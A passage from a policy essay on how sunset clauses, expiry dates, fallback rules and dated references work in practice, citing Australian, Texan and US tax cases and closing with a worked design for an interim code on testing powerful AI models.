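| US tax provisions that expired at the end of 2014 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 (100%), all renewed or made permanent |

The Australian figures come from an official review quoted in Stephen Argument's *Is ‘Sunsetting’ Limping Off into the Sunset?*, and the Texan ones from the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The Australian record looks best, but the early lists included very old texts that probably had few defenders. Regulations from before 1930, for example, expired in April 2015, according to Ramesh's briefing for the Australian Parliament, *Legislation Amendment (Sunsetting Review and Other Measures) Bill 2018*. Some of the 809 may also not have reached their sunset date when they were counted.

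The Texan figures understate the effect of the reviews, because legislators often change an agency they decide to keep. A review in 2018 and 2019 found that the state's alcohol laws had hardly changed since 1935, and legislators then cut the number of licence types from 75 to 36. However, the laws had stayed that way even though Texas had been holding sunset reviews for four decades.

The tax provisions are the weakest evidence about interim codes, because Congress often never meant them to end. A tax break with an end date looks cheaper in the official budget estimates. Kysar cites a congressional list from 2010 with 251 expiring provisions, compared with 15 to 18 on similar lists around 1990. Some did end, and Sherlock's example is the tax incentives for ethanol fuel, which dated back to 1978 and expired after 2011. Government auditors had found that the incentives didn't increase consumption,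 because another law already required the use of such fuels.

### How expiry fails

Sunset clauses most often fail through routine renewal. Congress renewed the research tax credit 16 times between 1981 and 2015, then made it permanent (Guenther, 2022, *Federal Research Tax Credit*). Sherlock notes that Congress often extends temporary tax provisions without systematic review.

Even the Australian department that runs the expiry system renewed its own directions on government legal work at the last minute. They were due to lapse in April 2016. The Attorney-General postponed the date by a year, the most the law then allowed, and remade the directions on 29 March 2017, three days before the new date, with further updates still to come. The law has since allowed longer postponements, and in 2022 the government postponed the expiry of a group of instruments by two years (Australian Government,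 2022).

Ministers can also exempt a regulation from expiry altogether. In 2016 the Australian government exempted its migration regulations, which were then 22 years old. It argued that rewriting them would cost a great deal and that it already kept them up to date. Argument, who advised the Senate committee that questioned the decision, replies that if they were up to date, remaking them should have been easy. The government exempted the company law regulations in 2017. These exempted regulations were long and affected many people, so expiry removed minor rules more reliably than important ones.

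The second failure is lobbying at each renewal. In Kysar's account, legislators can collect campaign contributions every time a tax break is about to expire, and lobbyists can charge for saving it. One lobbyist described telling clients that a permanent extension was a long shot and then securing a single year, after which "your client thinks you're a hero". A member of Congress, asked why these provisions weren't made permanent, replied, "I'd lose all my friends!" These are anecdotes, but they fit the renewal record. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, similarly complains that interest groups use sunset bills to enlarge the agencies under review, because legislators have to pass those bills.

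The third failure is a gap in which no rule applies. Several tax breaks lapsed at the end of 2025, including a credit for employers who hire veterans, former prisoners and people from other disadvantaged groups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions That Expired in 2025* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Expired Tax Breaks Spur Corporate Push for Retroactive Fixes* (2026) reports that legislators have regularly let such provisions lapse for a year or more and then renewed them retroactively. That works for taxes because the government can refund the money, but renewing a safety rule retroactively can't get a product tested before a release that has already happened.

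Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a study of US states from 1963 to 2022 that helps to explain the mixed record. Sunset laws worked best where people believed the legislature might really let an agency or rule expire and where renewal took a deliberate decision. Laws that applied to agencies brought the most consistent economic gains, while those that applied to rules helped only when legislators examined the rules properly. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes the study.

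### Ending the legal benefit and keeping the text

An expiry date on a voluntary code may achieve little, because the text remains available after it expires. Legislators can, however, end the legal advantage of following the code, which was enough to move the ten firms to the better standard. Ending that advantage counters switching costs and network benefits because it gives all users the same date to leave.

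Australia used a sunset clause for a code of practice on safety aboard ships. A ship operator that breaks the code has to convince a court that it met its legal duties in some other way. The code dated from May 2000. Its approval was due to lapse on 1 April 2017, while a working group of unions, employers and the maritime regulator was still revising the code. The minister approved the same text again, and a clause in the Australian Government's *Seacare Authority Code of Practice Approval 2017* (2017) limited the new approval to two years.

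The revised code took effect on 1 January 2019, three months before the deadline. The Australian Government's *Seacare Authority Code of Practice Approval 2018* (2018) describes the 2017 approval as an "interim measure", so this is a rare interim code that ended early. The working group had unanimously supported the extension but found it harder to agree on the successor. According to the employers' association AREEA, the minister approved the new code even though AREEA and a shipowners' group in the working group had advised that the code wasn't best practice. The minister's power to decide without consensus probably explains the timing as much as the deadline does.

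Ending leniency works only if a code's users have something to move to. If regulators had ended it before the better standard existed, the ten firms would have kept the old code and been worse off.

### A successor on the first day, and a fallback if it is late

Commissioning the successor on the day the code comes out also helps when attention is scarce, because somebody has the job and the money before the subject stops being urgent. The UK came close to this with Ofcom, but the American audit standards show that a funded body also needs a deadline. But the drafters then start before anyone knows how well the code works, which is the European Commission's reason for not yet requesting standards for general-purpose AI models. A compromise is to commission the work at once but settle the most uncertain parts only after a first review.

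A fallback rule applies automatically if the successor is late. It counters blocked votes and companies that gain from the old text, because delay no longer preserves what they have. Suppose that companies and safety groups can each block a new standard, and that they value the possible results like this:

| | The code stays | The new standard | The fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 8 | 4 |
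| Safety groups | 4 | 8 | 5 |

If the code stays in force when the standard is delayed, the companies block the standard, because the code is worth 10 to them and the standard 8. If the fallback takes effect instead, both sides want the standard. But if the safety groups valued the fallback at 9, they would block the standard. Drafters therefore need a fallback that both sides like less than a reasonable successor.

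*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* makes a similar argument. The EU's rule on scanning messages has the interim rule itself as its fallback, which is the wrong kind.

Fallbacks can also produce a result that hardly anybody wants. Kysar describes a hypothetical Congress that has repealed the tax on inherited estates for one year. Before the repeal, the tax applied to estates above $1 million, and a majority now wants a threshold of $3.5 million. If opponents block the bill to raise it, the $1 million threshold returns, although the majority would rather have kept the repeal.

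A fallback must also be believable. In Texas, the fallback is closing the agency, but nobody was going to leave the state without a transport department. When the bill to continue that department failed in 2009, the legislature held a short special session to save it, according to the Texas Comptroller. The common specifications in Article 41 of the AI Act have a different flaw as a fallback, since they provide no penalty for failing to request a standard.

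### Reviews and dated references

A scheduled review takes the fewest resources of these tools and is the easiest to ignore, as the IETF did with its yearly reviews of Proposed Standards. When Australia exempted its migration regulations from expiry, it promised to review them every ten years. Argument points out that the government didn't have to publish the results or change anything. Reviews of Texas state agencies matter because the report is public and the agency closes if legislators do nothing. The state's Sunset Advisory Commission calculates that about 80 per cent of its recommendations to legislators since 2001 have become law.

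A dated reference names one version of a text, such as "the code of 1 July 2027", while an undated one refers to whichever version is current. With an undated reference, whoever writes the code can change other people's legal duties by editing it. A dated reference leaves that decision to the legislature or the contract partners. It also shows how old the text is, which the PCAOB's renumbering of its borrowed standards did not.

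But dated references can freeze a rule, as happened with the 1968 exposure limits. When a Senate committee asked how the Australian shipping code referred to other documents, the minister replied that the industry had had 17 years to become familiar with them. The code's 2018 version adopts outside documents as amended from time to time, because ideas about managing risk change, but it lists some technical standards by year, the oldest from 1995. A dated reference that expires would avoid both problems but would require more paperwork.

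### A worked design for an interim AI safety code

Suppose a legislature has required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities, without specifying how. A regulator writes a voluntary code that gives the details until a formal standard is ready. The dates below are invented, but the lengths of time come from the cases.

| Clause | Date or trigger | Main cost |
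|---|---|---|
| Companies that follow version 1 of the code count as meeting the testing duty | 1 July 2027 to 1 July 2031 | Companies may avoid investments that take longer than four years to pay off |
| The regulator commissions and pays for the standard | Commissioned on 1 July 2027, due on 1 January 2031 | Drafting starts before anyone has much experience with the code |
| An outside body reviews the code and publishes its findings, and the regulator has to answer within three months | 1 January 2029, and after any serious incident with a model whose developer followed the code | Companies must share test results, including embarrassing ones |
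| If there is no standard, an approved outside assessor must check each model before release | Text published on 1 January 2030, in force from 1 July 2031 | The regulator may write a rule that it never uses; if it does use it, releases slow down |
| The legislature may extend the code's legal benefit once, by 12 months, in a recorded vote | Only if a complete draft of the standard has passed its first ballot | Lobbyists get one more chance |
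| Laws and contracts cite the code by version, and an old version loses its legal benefit six months after a new one appears | Every revision | Companies and lawyers have to update their documents |

A four-year limit gives the CEN and CENELEC committee enough time if it works as fast as it did on its first AI standard, which took three years and five months. The new standard would then be ready in December 2030, leaving companies seven months to switch. At the pace of the crushed stone standard, it would arrive in March 2032, four months before the single extension ends. Two years would be too short at either pace, so legislators would have to renew the benefit, and renewal could become a habit. Eight years would give the drafters little reason to hurry.

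The four-year length is still a guess. Kysar argues that legislators can seldom know in advance when a rule will stop being useful. The review comes after 18 months because AI developers revise their methods much more often than every four years, and the code needs new versions before it expires.

The fallback is the most burdensome clause. If an outside check takes six weeks and a company releases four models a year, one after another, it spends 24 weeks a year waiting. That delay is long enough to make companies help finish the standard. But safety groups might prefer the fallback and stall, so the regulator should ask both sides about it before fixing the text. The legislature's general testing duty never expires, so there would be no gap like the one in the EU's scanning rule.

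The regulator could also avoid the end date by reissuing the code under another name, much as ICANN continued its expired emergency rules through an interim policy. To prevent this, the law would have to deny the reissued code the legal benefit the original had.

A regulator without a statute behind it could commission a successor to its code, publish reviews and number the versions, but it couldn't impose the outside checks in this design. The signatories of a pledge like the Paris Call could do even less, though they could agree on an expiry date.

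No clause can bind a later legislature, which can extend the code's benefit as often as it likes. Earlier research cited in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) suggests that temporary laws pass more easily, so the end date may help legislators accept the design. Legislators would be most tempted to drop the fallback, since companies would oppose it. Without it, companies would have no legally safe way to show compliance if the standard were late, and legislators would probably extend the code's benefit again.
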